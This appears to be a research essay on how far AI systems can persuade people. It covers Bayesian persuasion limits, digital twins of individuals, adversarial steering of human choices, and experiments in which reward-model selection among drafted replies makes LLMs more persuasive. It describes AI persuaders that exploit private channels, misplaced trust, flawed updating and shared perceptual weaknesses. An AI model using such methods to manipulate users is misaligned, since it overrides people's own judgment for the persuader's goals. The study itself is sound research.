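A more suspicious Anna considers which kinds of charity would have sent each letter. A charity with a clean audit and almost no savings would have mentioned both facts, because together they would have made her certain. A charity that mentions only the audit must therefore be one of the two kinds that also have savings, so her posterior is 50%. She also works out that only the two worst kinds would say nothing. Her average posterior is then 50%, the same as her prior.

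### Finding the best scheme

Working out the prosecutor's best investigation takes one line of arithmetic. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* examines harder cases, such as a financial adviser who recommends one of several stocks. In one example, each of two stocks is equally likely to have low, moderate or high short-term returns, and only a moderate stock does well in the long run. The investor wants the highest short-term return, but the adviser wants the investor to choose a stock that does well in the long run. If the adviser tells the investor everything or nothing, the investor picks a moderate stock a third of the time. If the adviser recommends the moderate stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise picks at random, the investor does best to follow the advice and gets a moderate stock 5/9 of the time.

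When the persuader can list every possible state of the world, a computer can find the best scheme quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. But 60 stocks with three possible returns each have about 10²⁸ combinations, too many to list. If the stocks are independent and all alike, a fast method still finds the best scheme, and a simpler scheme that reports on each stock separately achieves at least 63% of the best scheme's value when payoffs are never negative. If the stocks are independent but differ from one another, even calculating what the best scheme would achieve is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

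A persuader that can draw random samples of possible states can use a fast method to come within any chosen margin of the best result, which is often all it needs. The formula in the proof gives about 1.5 billion samples for ten actions and an error of 0.1 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1, though far fewer might be enough in practice. The method works only if the receiver will follow advice that is slightly worse for her than her best option. If she won't, no fixed number of samples guarantees the persuader even a small share of the best payoff. More computing power doesn't help, because the persuader lacks information.

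In the courtroom example, the best investigation leaves the judge exactly indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so it fails if the prosecutor slightly overestimates her prior. If her prior is really 29%, a report of guilt raises her belief only to 48.8%, and she never convicts. The prosecutor could leave a margin by accusing only 30% of the innocent, which would work for any prior above about 23% but yield convictions in only 51% of cases when the prior is 30%. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies this problem for a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior, although the judge does. The form of the message can also matter when receivers are imprecise. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) considers receivers who may take any action close to their best one, and describes simple cases where plain recommendations achieve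 at most half of what richer messages could.

Conditions that let a persuader achieve more can also make the best strategy harder to compute. Hoefer and colleagues show that when the persuader has verifiable evidence and neither side can commit in advance, a fast method always finds an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. A persuader who can commit may do better by an unlimited factor, but they proved that this version of the problem is hard to approximate. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) gives a method whose running time grows exponentially but whose performance guarantee depends only on what the persuader can learn, so a faster computer would finish sooner without improving the guarantee.

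### Persuading many people at once

The ceiling applies to each receiver separately, so a persuader who needs only one of many can sometimes get around it. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (Dughmi and Xu, 2016) gives an example, shown here with 99 people. An investment has a 1% chance of being good, and each person invests if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be good, so a promoter can't get any one person to invest more than 2% of the time. He announces that he will privately tell everyone to invest if the investment is good, and one person chosen at random if it is bad. Anyone told to invest knows that the two cases are equally likely, so she invests, and the promoter always gets at least one investor.

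The promoter always gets at least one investor this way. If he had to make the same announcement to everyone, he would get investors only 2% of the time. A chatbot that talks to each user separately has private channels like the promoter's. The scheme works only if people don't tell each other what advice they got, because a lone investor who learned that nobody else had been advised to invest would know the investment was bad.

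Public messages can also be powerful. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, describe three voters who each favour a different one of a candidate's three possible positions. Each voter values voting for him at 1 if he holds her favoured position and −1 if he doesn't, and voting for his rival at −1/4. If the voters know nothing, each gives her favoured position a one-in-three chance, so a vote for him is worth −1/3 and all three choose the rival. If they know his position, he gets one vote. But his campaign can truthfully rule out one of the two positions he doesn't hold, chosen at random. The two voters who favour the remaining positions then see an even chance, so a vote for him is worth 0 to them, more than the −1/4 for his rival, and he always wins by two votes to one.

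Dughmi and Xu prove that, with many voters, it is NP-hard to find a public message that comes within any constant factor of the best result, even if the persuader only wants as many of them as possible to act. *Designing Information in a Forest* (2026) proves that the problem is also hard in an intermediate case, where receivers form a branching communication hierarchy.

Castiglioni and colleagues make the task easier by assuming that voters will follow advice slightly against their interests. They prove that approximating the best scheme still takes more steps than any fixed power of the problem's size, but their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that some logic problems take exponential time in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) rejects this hypothesis, and *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026)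 reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026.

The lower bound may still be true, but it no longer has a proof. Dughmi and Xu's result assumes only that P ≠ NP, which the refutation doesn't disprove, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* The refutation doesn't help anyone persuade voters yet, either. Voss reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats trying every possibility only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. But the refutation shows that a limit can disappear if it rests on an unproved assumption about computation, whereas the judge's 60% limit rests on arithmetic.

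Dividing the evidence among several sources can lower a persuader's maximum success rate. In an example from *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026), a machine has two components, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −2, and a buyer buys it if she expects the total to be at least zero. A vendor whose test sees both components can have it show only whether at least one is worth 1. The machine's average value when at least one is worth 1 is zero, so she buys 3/4 of the time. If a separate supplier tests each component without seeing the other, the vendor can get her to buy at most 3/5 of the time. Jia and colleagues prove that splitting up the evidence can reduce a 10% success rate to nearly 1%, but never below about 0.03%, however many independent sources there are.

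### A verifier who asks random questions

The prosecutor has an advantage because he chooses the test. In an interactive proof, by contrast, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The rules must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness) and prevent any prover from convincing her of a false one, except with a small probability (soundness).

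Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and has two balls that look the same to her. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin that he can't see, and swaps the balls only if it lands heads. Then she shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If they are the same, the coin toss leaves no trace for him to work from, so even a superintelligence would have only a one-in-two chance of being right. His chance of answering correctly in all of ten rounds is then 1 in 1,024, and his chance over twenty rounds is less than one in a million. Each correct answer doubles a Bayesian verifier's odds that he is telling the truth, so a verifier who began with 1% confidence would pass 99% after 14 rounds.

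The method extends to claims that the verifier could never check alone. Suppose a prover claims that a certain number of the 10¹⁸ possible sets of answers to sixty yes-or-no questions satisfy some rule. The verifier turns the rule into a polynomial that equals 1 when the answers satisfy it and 0 when they don't, so the claimed number is the sum of its values over all the sets. The prover sends a second polynomial that gives this sum as a function of the first answer. She checks that its values for "no" and "yes" add up to his total, replaces the first answer with a random number from a very large set, and asks him to justify the resulting value in the same way for the second question. After sixty rounds, she calculates the last value herself.

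A prover who lied about the total has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so at a random point the false one almost always gives another false value, which he must then defend, until the final check exposes him. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this method in 1990. Adi Shamir then extended it to every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including deciding who can force a win in many board games of limited length.

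This protection depends on the verifier following the procedure strictly. If the prover can see her hands in a mirror, he can answer correctly even when the balls are identical. If she excuses up to five mistakes in twenty rounds because he blames the light, a liar's chance of passing rises from one in a million to about one in 48. Even if verifiers excuse no mistakes, a liar who tries a million of them, with twenty rounds each, has a 61% chance of fooling at least one.

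It also depends on a claim that someone can test. The verifier learns that the balls differ in colour, but the proof doesn't support a further conclusion that the red one is valuable. Nobody knows how to write a similar test for "this charity deserves your money" or "you would be happier if you left your husband". Claims like these depend on facts that nobody can state precisely and on what the receiver values. A persuader can also prove several testable claims honestly, then rely on the trust this earns him when he makes one that the receiver can't test.

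### How far the theory applies to people

Kamenica (2019) restricts Bayesian persuasion to people who understand how the information they receive was produced and who respond to it rationally. People often fail to do this, and each kind of failure changes the limit on persuasion differently.

If a judge mistakes the prosecutor's laboratory for a neutral and accurate one, he can use it to report that every defendant is guilty, and she will convict them all. The ceiling no longer applies, even if her reasoning is otherwise faultless, because it depends on her knowing how he produced the evidence, and she is mistaken about his motives.

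Incorrect updating raises the ceiling by less. Suppose the judge reads the same laboratory report in two newspapers and treats the two accounts as independent evidence. The laboratory can then accuse about 65% of innocent defendants and she will still convict everyone it accuses, so the ceiling on convictions rises from 60% to 76%. With ten newspapers, the ceiling is 94%. A persuader who controls many apparently separate accounts could exploit this mistake without a better argument.

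Even a perfect reasoner can be easier to convince than the ceiling suggests if the two sides start with different priors. *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) examines this situation. The 60% is an average based on the judge's own prior. If 90% of the defendants are guilty but she still thinks that 30% are, the same investigation leads her to convict 94% of them. But as long as she knows how the investigation works, it can never get her to convict more than 3/7 of the innocent defendants, however many there are.

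The theory also assumes that what the receiver wants is fixed. Suppose the prosecutor could make the judge twice as upset about freeing a guilty person as about jailing an innocent one, without changing her beliefs about the defendant. She would then convict whenever she thought the probability of guilt was at least one third, and the ceiling would be 90%. Flattery, fear and loneliness may often work like this, by making an action more attractive without making any claim more probable.

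Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked whether the model could help people learn from AI systems that might also try to persuade them. Charlie Steiner replied that an AI might be able to make the judge do something other than update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Eric Neyman objected that the model assumes the persuader is truthful, when getting an AI to tell the truth is the larger problem. He also objected that the model needs a list of possible worlds in advance.

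The ceiling also holds for liars if the receiver knows that they may lie, so Neyman's point about truthfulness doesn't remove it. His point about the list is more serious, because Anna has no prior for a possibility she has never considered. If someone tells her of one, the theory doesn't limit how probable she may then think it.

A rational receiver with correct beliefs about the persuader can't lose on average by listening, because she could always ignore what she hears. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore suggest that systematic harm to receivers is a sign that they are not fully rational. Victims of fraud do lose on average, so they are either not fully rational, wrong about the persuader, or both.

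## How much data, computation and testing it takes to model one person

The strongest argument that persuasion is a search problem is that a persuader could test thousands of letters on a simulated Anna without needing to know why people change their minds. Mowshowitz extends this argument to conversations. He imagines an AI that starts by imitating the best human persuaders, reads every signal correctly, has unlimited time to think, and runs a tree search against simulated humans.

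Programs that play chess and Go often use tree search. The program examines several moves, the likely replies to each, its own next moves, and so on, spending most of its time on the branches that look best. A persuader that weighed ten remarks at each turn, and ten replies to each remark, would face 100 possible continuations after one exchange and 10²⁰ after ten. That is manageable, since Go programs cope with larger trees. But a Go program has the exact rules, so a move has the same effect on the real board as in the search, while the persuader can only guess how Anna will reply. If its simulation gets the gist of each reply right 90% of the time, it gets ten in a row right about 35% of the time. Searching again after each real reply helps a lot, but the persuader can't take back a remark that has offended her.

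### The argument from physics

The blogger titotal, who works in computational physics, argues that even a superintelligence could not simulate most real systems accurately. The main example is the band gap, which determines properties of a material such as the colour of an LED. Physicists know the equation for the band gap, but to solve it exactly for a salt crystal with 28 electrons, on a grid with ten points in each dimension, a computer would have to store a number for every possible arrangement of the electrons. Each electron has three coordinates, so 28 electrons have 84, and there are 10⁸⁴ arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

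Physicists therefore use approximate methods. In titotal's illustration, a fast method takes a minute for 100 electrons but often gets the band gap wrong by a factor of two. A more accurate method takes 100 minutes and still gets zinc oxide's band gap wrong by 11%. For 10,000 electrons, the faster method would take two years and the more accurate one 19,000 years. No method that titotal knew of could guarantee an error below 1% for any material.

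A person is harder to simulate than a crystal, and nobody has an equation for how a person behaves. titotal imagines a brain as 100 billion neurons, each either on or off, where a particular person's brain can differ from a known template only in a specified 1% of them. That still leaves 2 to the power of a billion possible states, a number with about 300 million digits. The simulation would also need to include anything else that affects the person's reply, such as an angry boss or a car alarm in the night.

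Even with unlimited computing power, the simulator would lack facts about the person. titotal describes an employee who has a password of at most ten characters and chats with an AI for a week, and asks whether the AI could guess the password on its first try from the chat alone. titotal's estimate of roughly 10¹⁴ possible passwords is too low. Ten characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give 36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possibilities. The estimate is about right for nine characters.

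The correction doesn't affect the argument. If the employee chose the password at random, the chat contains no information about it, and no computer can guess it with better odds than one in 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Most people choose less carefully, so the AI could improve its odds by favouring English words. But suppose it learns that the password is the name of the employee's first cat, which was named before the family adopted it. The AI would then have to work out what a stranger called a cat twenty years ago, and a week of chat about other things would barely help.

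### Why a persuader may not need to simulate a brain

The number of possible brain states is a poor measure of how hard a person is to predict. The air in a balloon has far more possible states than titotal's simplified brain, yet its temperature and pressure are enough to predict whether the balloon will burst. A persuader likewise needs only a behavioural model, meaning anything that predicts what Anna will do from what she has seen and done before. Good salesmen already use mental models of this kind. titotal accepts that rough models of people are useful, and that an AI could infer someone's age, native language and education from a week of chat, but expects rapidly diminishing returns after that.

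The password is also unusually hard to find because only one string works and a wrong guess gives no indication of how close it was. If one in a thousand possible letters would get Anna to donate, the persuader has far fewer possibilities to rule out. In a conversation, it can also see whether she is becoming more receptive, and it can ask her what her first cat was called. The password example applies best when success depends on a fact that the persuader can neither observe nor ask about, like the old feud between Anna's father and the reservoir contractor.

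The physics argument rules out an exact copy of Anna, but a persuader probably doesn't need one. It doesn't show how accurate a behavioural model of her can be, or how much testing it takes to reach that accuracy.

### The price of an evaluation signal

Suppose one letter gets 50% of its readers to donate and another gets 52%. A researcher comparing them usually accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

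A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1−*p*), which is about 0.25 here. If *n* people read each letter, the share who donate has variance 0.25/*n*. The difference between the two shares has twice that variance, so its standard error, the typical size of its random variation, is √(0.5/*n*). To pass the 5% test, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors higher still, which makes 2.8 in all:

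0.02 = 2.8 × √(0.5/*n*), so *n* = 0.5 × (2.8/0.02)² = 9,800.

The researcher therefore needs about 9,800 people for each letter. Telling 51% from 50% takes about 39,000, because halving the difference quadruples the number, but telling 70% from 50% takes only about 90. A persuader needs many people to test small improvements to a decent letter, but far fewer per letter when looking for one with an enormous effect, if there is one.

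A persuader can also accept weaker evidence than a researcher would. If it tests each letter on 1,000 readers and uses whichever did better, it will choose the right one about 81% of the time. A company with a hundred million users could run thousands of such tests a day, as long as it could observe the outcomes. Donations and clicks are easy to observe, but changes of belief are harder.

None of this works on Anna alone, because the persuader sees her make only one decision, and a single yes or no is consistent with almost any probability. To learn whether a letter has a 52% or a 50% chance of persuading her, the persuader would have to give it to her thousands of times and wipe her memory after each reading. It can pool data from other people instead, but then it has to assume that Anna resembles them. Pooling finds the best letter for an average reader, and finding the best letter for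 each of fifty types of reader takes about fifty times as many people.

Simulating readers takes so little computation that the accuracy of the simulations matters much more than their number. Suppose the real effects of the charity's letters on Anna follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the simulation's errors also follow a bell curve. If the charity sends her the letter with the highest simulated score, the expected gain over an average letter is 2 points multiplied by the correlation between simulated and real effects, and by the top score's expected distance above the mean, measured in standard deviations. That distance is about 3.24 for a thousand letters and 4.86 for a million.

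| Correlation between simulated and real effects | Gain from the best of 1,000 letters | Gain from the best of 1,000,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| 0.5 | 3.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 0.85 | 5.5 points | 8.3 points |
| 1 | 6.5 points | 9.7 points |

On these assumptions, the persuader gains much more from a better model of Anna than from a longer search. Searching a thousand times as many letters raises the gain by half, while raising the correlation from 0.2 to 0.85 more than quadruples it. The gain from a long search is even smaller than in the table if the simulation occasionally makes a huge error.

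### Predicting the average response

Language models are already good at forecasting how a large group will respond. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants. The researchers asked GPT-4 to play people from a representative sample under each condition and compared its answers across conditions. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, making them at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions. Memorization can't explain all of this accuracy, because many of the studies were published after GPT-4's training data ended.

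Behaviour outside surveys may be harder to forecast. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature. The predictions were particularly weak for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, which are subjects political persuaders often work on.

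A persuader with a simulation this good would be near the third row of the table only if the 0.85 applied to its own problem. Hewitt and colleagues' figure covers hundreds of very different treatments, some far more effective than others. A thousand drafts of one fundraising letter differ much less in their effects, so they are harder to rank. The figure also describes the average American rather than Anna, the person the charity wants to know about.

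### Predicting one person

A digital twin is a language model that is given detailed information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would. The best-known twins come from Joon Sung Park's team, which interviewed about 1,000 people for two hours each. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these twins scored 0.83 on a large social survey and 0.66 on economic games, where 1 means that a twin matches a person's answers as well as the person does when asked again two weeks later. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74 on the survey. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions. These twins matched people's answers 88% as well as people matched their own when asked again.

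These scores can be high even if the program knows nothing about the individual. If people rate the importance of clean drinking water at 95 out of 100 on average, a program that answers 95 for everybody will nearly always be close. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared language models with this strategy in four datasets. Giving everyone the average answer beat the models in all four, by 1 to 3 points out of 100. In the dataset of 2,000 twins, the average answer reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the twins reached 89.0%.

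Ahn and colleagues then looked only at how far each person's answer departed from the average. The models explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variance in these departures. When the same people answered the same questions about four weeks apart, 61.2% of the variance was stable and the rest was noise. The twins in that dataset explained 5.3% of the variance, about an eleventh of the stable part.

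Most of what is stable about a person's answers is specific to the question. A person might like jazz more than most people do and coriander less, and neither fact follows from a general description of their character. These specific traits made up 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, and the twins recovered about a tenth of them. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. This is an everyday version of titotal's cat example, and it suggests that a persuader who wants to know what Anna thinks about something will learn more by asking her than by studying everything else about her.

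*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) ran 19 new studies with people from the same pool and compared their answers with their digital twins' on 164 outcomes. Across people, the correlation between the humans' answers and the twins' averaged 0.20. Each twin was given answers that had taken its human counterpart nearly two and a half hours to provide, but it was no more accurate than a twin given only 14 demographic facts.

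| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues also calculate that the twins' average answer to a question is about as accurate as the average from ten real people. That is far fewer than the 9,800 needed to tell 52% from 50%. But a persuader comparing two letters would do better than this implies, because some of the twins' errors would affect both letters equally and cancel out.

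Persuaders could also combine simulated and real people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* describes simulated answers as unreliable substitutes for human ones and studies them as extra measurements within experiments on real people. The better the model predicts individuals, the fewer real readers the experiment needs. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with readers' decisions, the number needed falls by 0.2², or 4%, from 9,800 to about 9,400. Simulations are more useful for discarding the worst letters before any real person sees them.

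Newer models and more training have not fixed the problem so far. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of the individual variation than the older GPT-4.1, and training models on people's answers made them worse at explaining the question-specific part of that variation. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. The models' predictions mostly stayed close to what they would predict for anyone, though GPT-4 was a partial exception.

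Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which learned from other people's answers to the same question. It explained 15.4% of the individual variation, compared with 5.3% for the twins, so the records held information that the language models didn't use. The twins predicted support for government policies much better than answers to other questions, which matters for political persuasion. The 61.2% limit applies to someone who predicts Anna's answer weeks in advance. A persuader who is talking to her now might be able to exceed it by observing her mood, which may account for some of the noise.

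### Following a belief through a conversation

All these twins answered survey questions, but a persuader needs to predict how a person will react to arguments. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* by having GPT-5 argue with volunteers about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". The volunteers rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of GPT-5's messages. The volunteers fell into two groups of similar size. One group ended about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other moved about 44 points, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted part of the way back.

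Moore and colleagues then replaced the volunteers with language models playing the listener, as most earlier simulations had done. They also wrote a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or that it was false. It moved the plain simulated listeners about 8 points more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case, on internet censorship, repetition moved the simulated listener by 89 points, compared with less than one for GPT-5. A tree search against this kind of listener would rank repetition as the best way to persuade people.

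Their own simulated listener instead stores a small network of related beliefs, such as whether short videos damage attention, and updates them by a fixed rule after each message. The repetitive persuader came last of six against this listener, after coming first or second against the plain ones. A language model judge also rated the new listener's behaviour about as human as that of real people.

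It is easier to simulate a plausible person than to predict what a particular person will believe. In a test on a single claim, Moore and colleagues used simulations of real participants to predict their final beliefs. The average error was 14.3 points for the belief network and 14.5 for a plain language model. When they instead used the final beliefs of another real person with similar starting beliefs, the error was 15.1. The sample was small, but on this evidence a simulation of a person predicts their beliefs about as well as a stranger who starts with the same opinions. Moore and colleagues warn that optimising a persuader against an inaccurate simulation may favour the wrong strategies.

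### Searching for human weaknesses

In much simpler tasks, researchers have simulated people, searched the simulation for a way to influence them, and used the result on real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) asked people to choose repeatedly between two squares, either of which might pay a cent. A program called the adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn. It had to give each square 25 rewards in total, and it was designed to make people prefer one of them.

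Dezfouli and colleagues judged that training the adversary on people would take too many trials, so they first fitted a small neural network to the choices of 484 people. They then trained the adversary against this network for hundreds of thousands of steps. The adversary learned to place the favoured square's rewards where people would find them and to "burn" the other square's rewards on turns when people were unlikely to choose it. It got 157 new people to choose the favoured square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for someone with no preference.

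The figure in simulation had been 76.4%, so the effect was about a quarter smaller with real people. Training the adversary on the wrong model would have weakened the effect much more. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, with no human data, achieved only 58% when Dezfouli and colleagues ran it against their model of human choice.

They also tested the adversary on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary rearranged the order of the shapes, which raised the average number of mistakes in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7. In the other, people invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. It learned to repay generously at first and then keep more once people trusted it.

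These results support the claim that a persuader doesn't need a brain simulation, since the networks that stood in for people had at most ten units. A fitted model may not be necessary either. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an algorithm based on a hunch that people are drawn to regular patterns. It rewarded the favoured square in a pattern that people could follow, and broke the pattern whenever they tried the other square. In a competition on the same kind of task with 3,521 participants, it led people to choose the favoured square 69.8% of the time, more than any other entry. Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math* describes a different winner, a schedule built on a mathematical model of choice that beat schedules based on intuition. The two accounts probably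 differ because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm reacted to each person's choices, while other entries fixed their rewards in advance.

Adversarial examples are images with small changes that fool neural networks. These changes can also influence people, though researchers long assumed they didn't. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two slightly altered copies of one photograph and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. With unlimited time to look, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Google DeepMind (2024) adds that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

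Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects with stronger changes and a better model. They designed the changes using networks that were trained to withstand adversarial examples and that respond to images more like people do. Participants saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second and then picked one of nine animal categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture, and 60% matched the category the researchers had chosen, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed with an ordinary network had no such targeted effect on people.

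Gaziv and colleagues needed no information about the individual viewers, because people's visual systems are similar enough for the same picture to work on strangers. Opinions vary more, as the twin studies show, so these experiments are weak evidence that a machine could find the one message that would persuade Anna. They are better evidence that a machine with a good model of people in general could find a weakness that everyone shares, if one exists.

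All these tasks are very different from a considered decision. A participant who calls an altered picture of a frog a dog may be fairly describing what it now looks like, and has no reason to care about the answer. In the competition with the two squares, participants facing the winning algorithm earned about 28 cents if they showed little preference for either square and about 25 cents otherwise, so a participant who was steered lost roughly three cents and had little reason to suspect anything. Someone deciding whether to hand over their savings has much more to lose, and can stop to think or ask a friend.

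## Experiments on what makes AI persuaders stronger

Researchers can test whether more computation makes an AI more persuasive by varying one feature at a time, such as its size, training or instructions, and measuring how far people's opinions move. So far, more computation has produced larger effects, but each further gain requires many times more computation than the last, and changes that need less computation have often helped more.

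### Single messages

The first large test varied model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 messages of about 200 words on ten American policy issues. They then surveyed 25,982 adults. Most read one message first, and a control group read nothing.

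A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. A tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count). Another 2.9 points would take another tenfold increase, a pattern the researchers called diminishing returns.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found a mundane explanation for the advantage of large models. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the right side. Once they adjusted for this score, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had the highest possible score, so the researchers expected an "imminent ceiling" on what size could add. They estimated this ceiling at about 12 points, but warned that it might be higher for models trained to persuade, and that long conversations might bring out abilities that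 a short message could not.

### The same question with conversations

Their next study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), tested both possibilities. In three experiments, British adults argued with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The experiments included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with the model, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

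GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5 the gap was 3.6 points. A month later, the effect of the GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the written message had fallen to 3.0. The later figures are uncertain by a point or more, but most of what conversation added appears to have been temporary.

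### Ten times the compute

This time Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The largest model was trained with about 60,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The cleanest evidence comes from ten open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. Among these, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.83 points. The smallest model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. The gains may already have been shrinking within this range. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama used about nine times the compute of the 8-billion version and moved people 2.7 points more. The 405-billion version used six times the compute of the 70-billion version and added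 only 0.75 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scale had no reliable effect among commercial models, which their developers had post-trained (trained further to shape how they behave) in ways the researchers couldn't see. The estimated effect was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though both were probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points, and the two versions were thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in post-training. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times the compute to gain 3.5 points from scale alone.

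### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The experiments also included a small search of the kind the charity might run on Anna. For the evaluation signal, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to some point and predict how persuaded the person would end up. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. A model that scores another model's output in this way is called a reward model.

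Each time the participant wrote something, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies. The reward model scored each draft given the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This search is much simpler than the one Mowshowitz imagines, because the program never works through what the participant might say back. It relies on the reward model's single estimate of where each reply will lead.

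For the open models, choosing among twelve replies this way added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The 8-billion-parameter Llama gained the most, rising from 5.9 to 9.0. Without the reward model, the 405-billion-parameter version reached only 7.6, even though it had used fifty times as much training compute.

University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be made "as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". That is true of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment, but not of GPT-4.5, which scored 11.4. A large model also chose the small model's words. Copying the method would require a capable reward model and tens of thousands of conversations with real people whose opinions had been measured before and after. A company or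 a government could do this, but it would take much more than a laptop.

Training the open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations added just 0.26 points, which could be chance. Perhaps some of those conversations went well because the participant was easy to persuade, which would make them less useful to imitate.

The reward model also did little for commercial models, adding 0.6 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the drafts differ less in quality. They also think the search could be improved, because all the drafts in any one conversation followed the same strategy.

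The gain from drafting more replies would grow slowly, as with the charity's letters to Anna. If the scores follow a bell curve, going from 12 drafts to 1,000 would roughly double the gain for the open models, from 2.3 points to 4.6, but would require more than eighty times as much work. Even this estimate assumes that the reward model would be just as reliable at picking out extreme replies, and it probably wouldn't be.

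### What kind of message wins

The researchers gave each persuader one of eight instructions. The table shows results from the third experiment, which used only commercial models. The effects are in points, relative to a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

| Instruction | Effect | Checkable claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Use any mix of the strategies | +1.9 | 12.4 |
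| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic instruction | 0 | 4.3 |
| Tell stories | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Show that other people agree | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −1.8 | 2.1 |
| Draw out the person's views before arguing | −3.5 | 2.4 |

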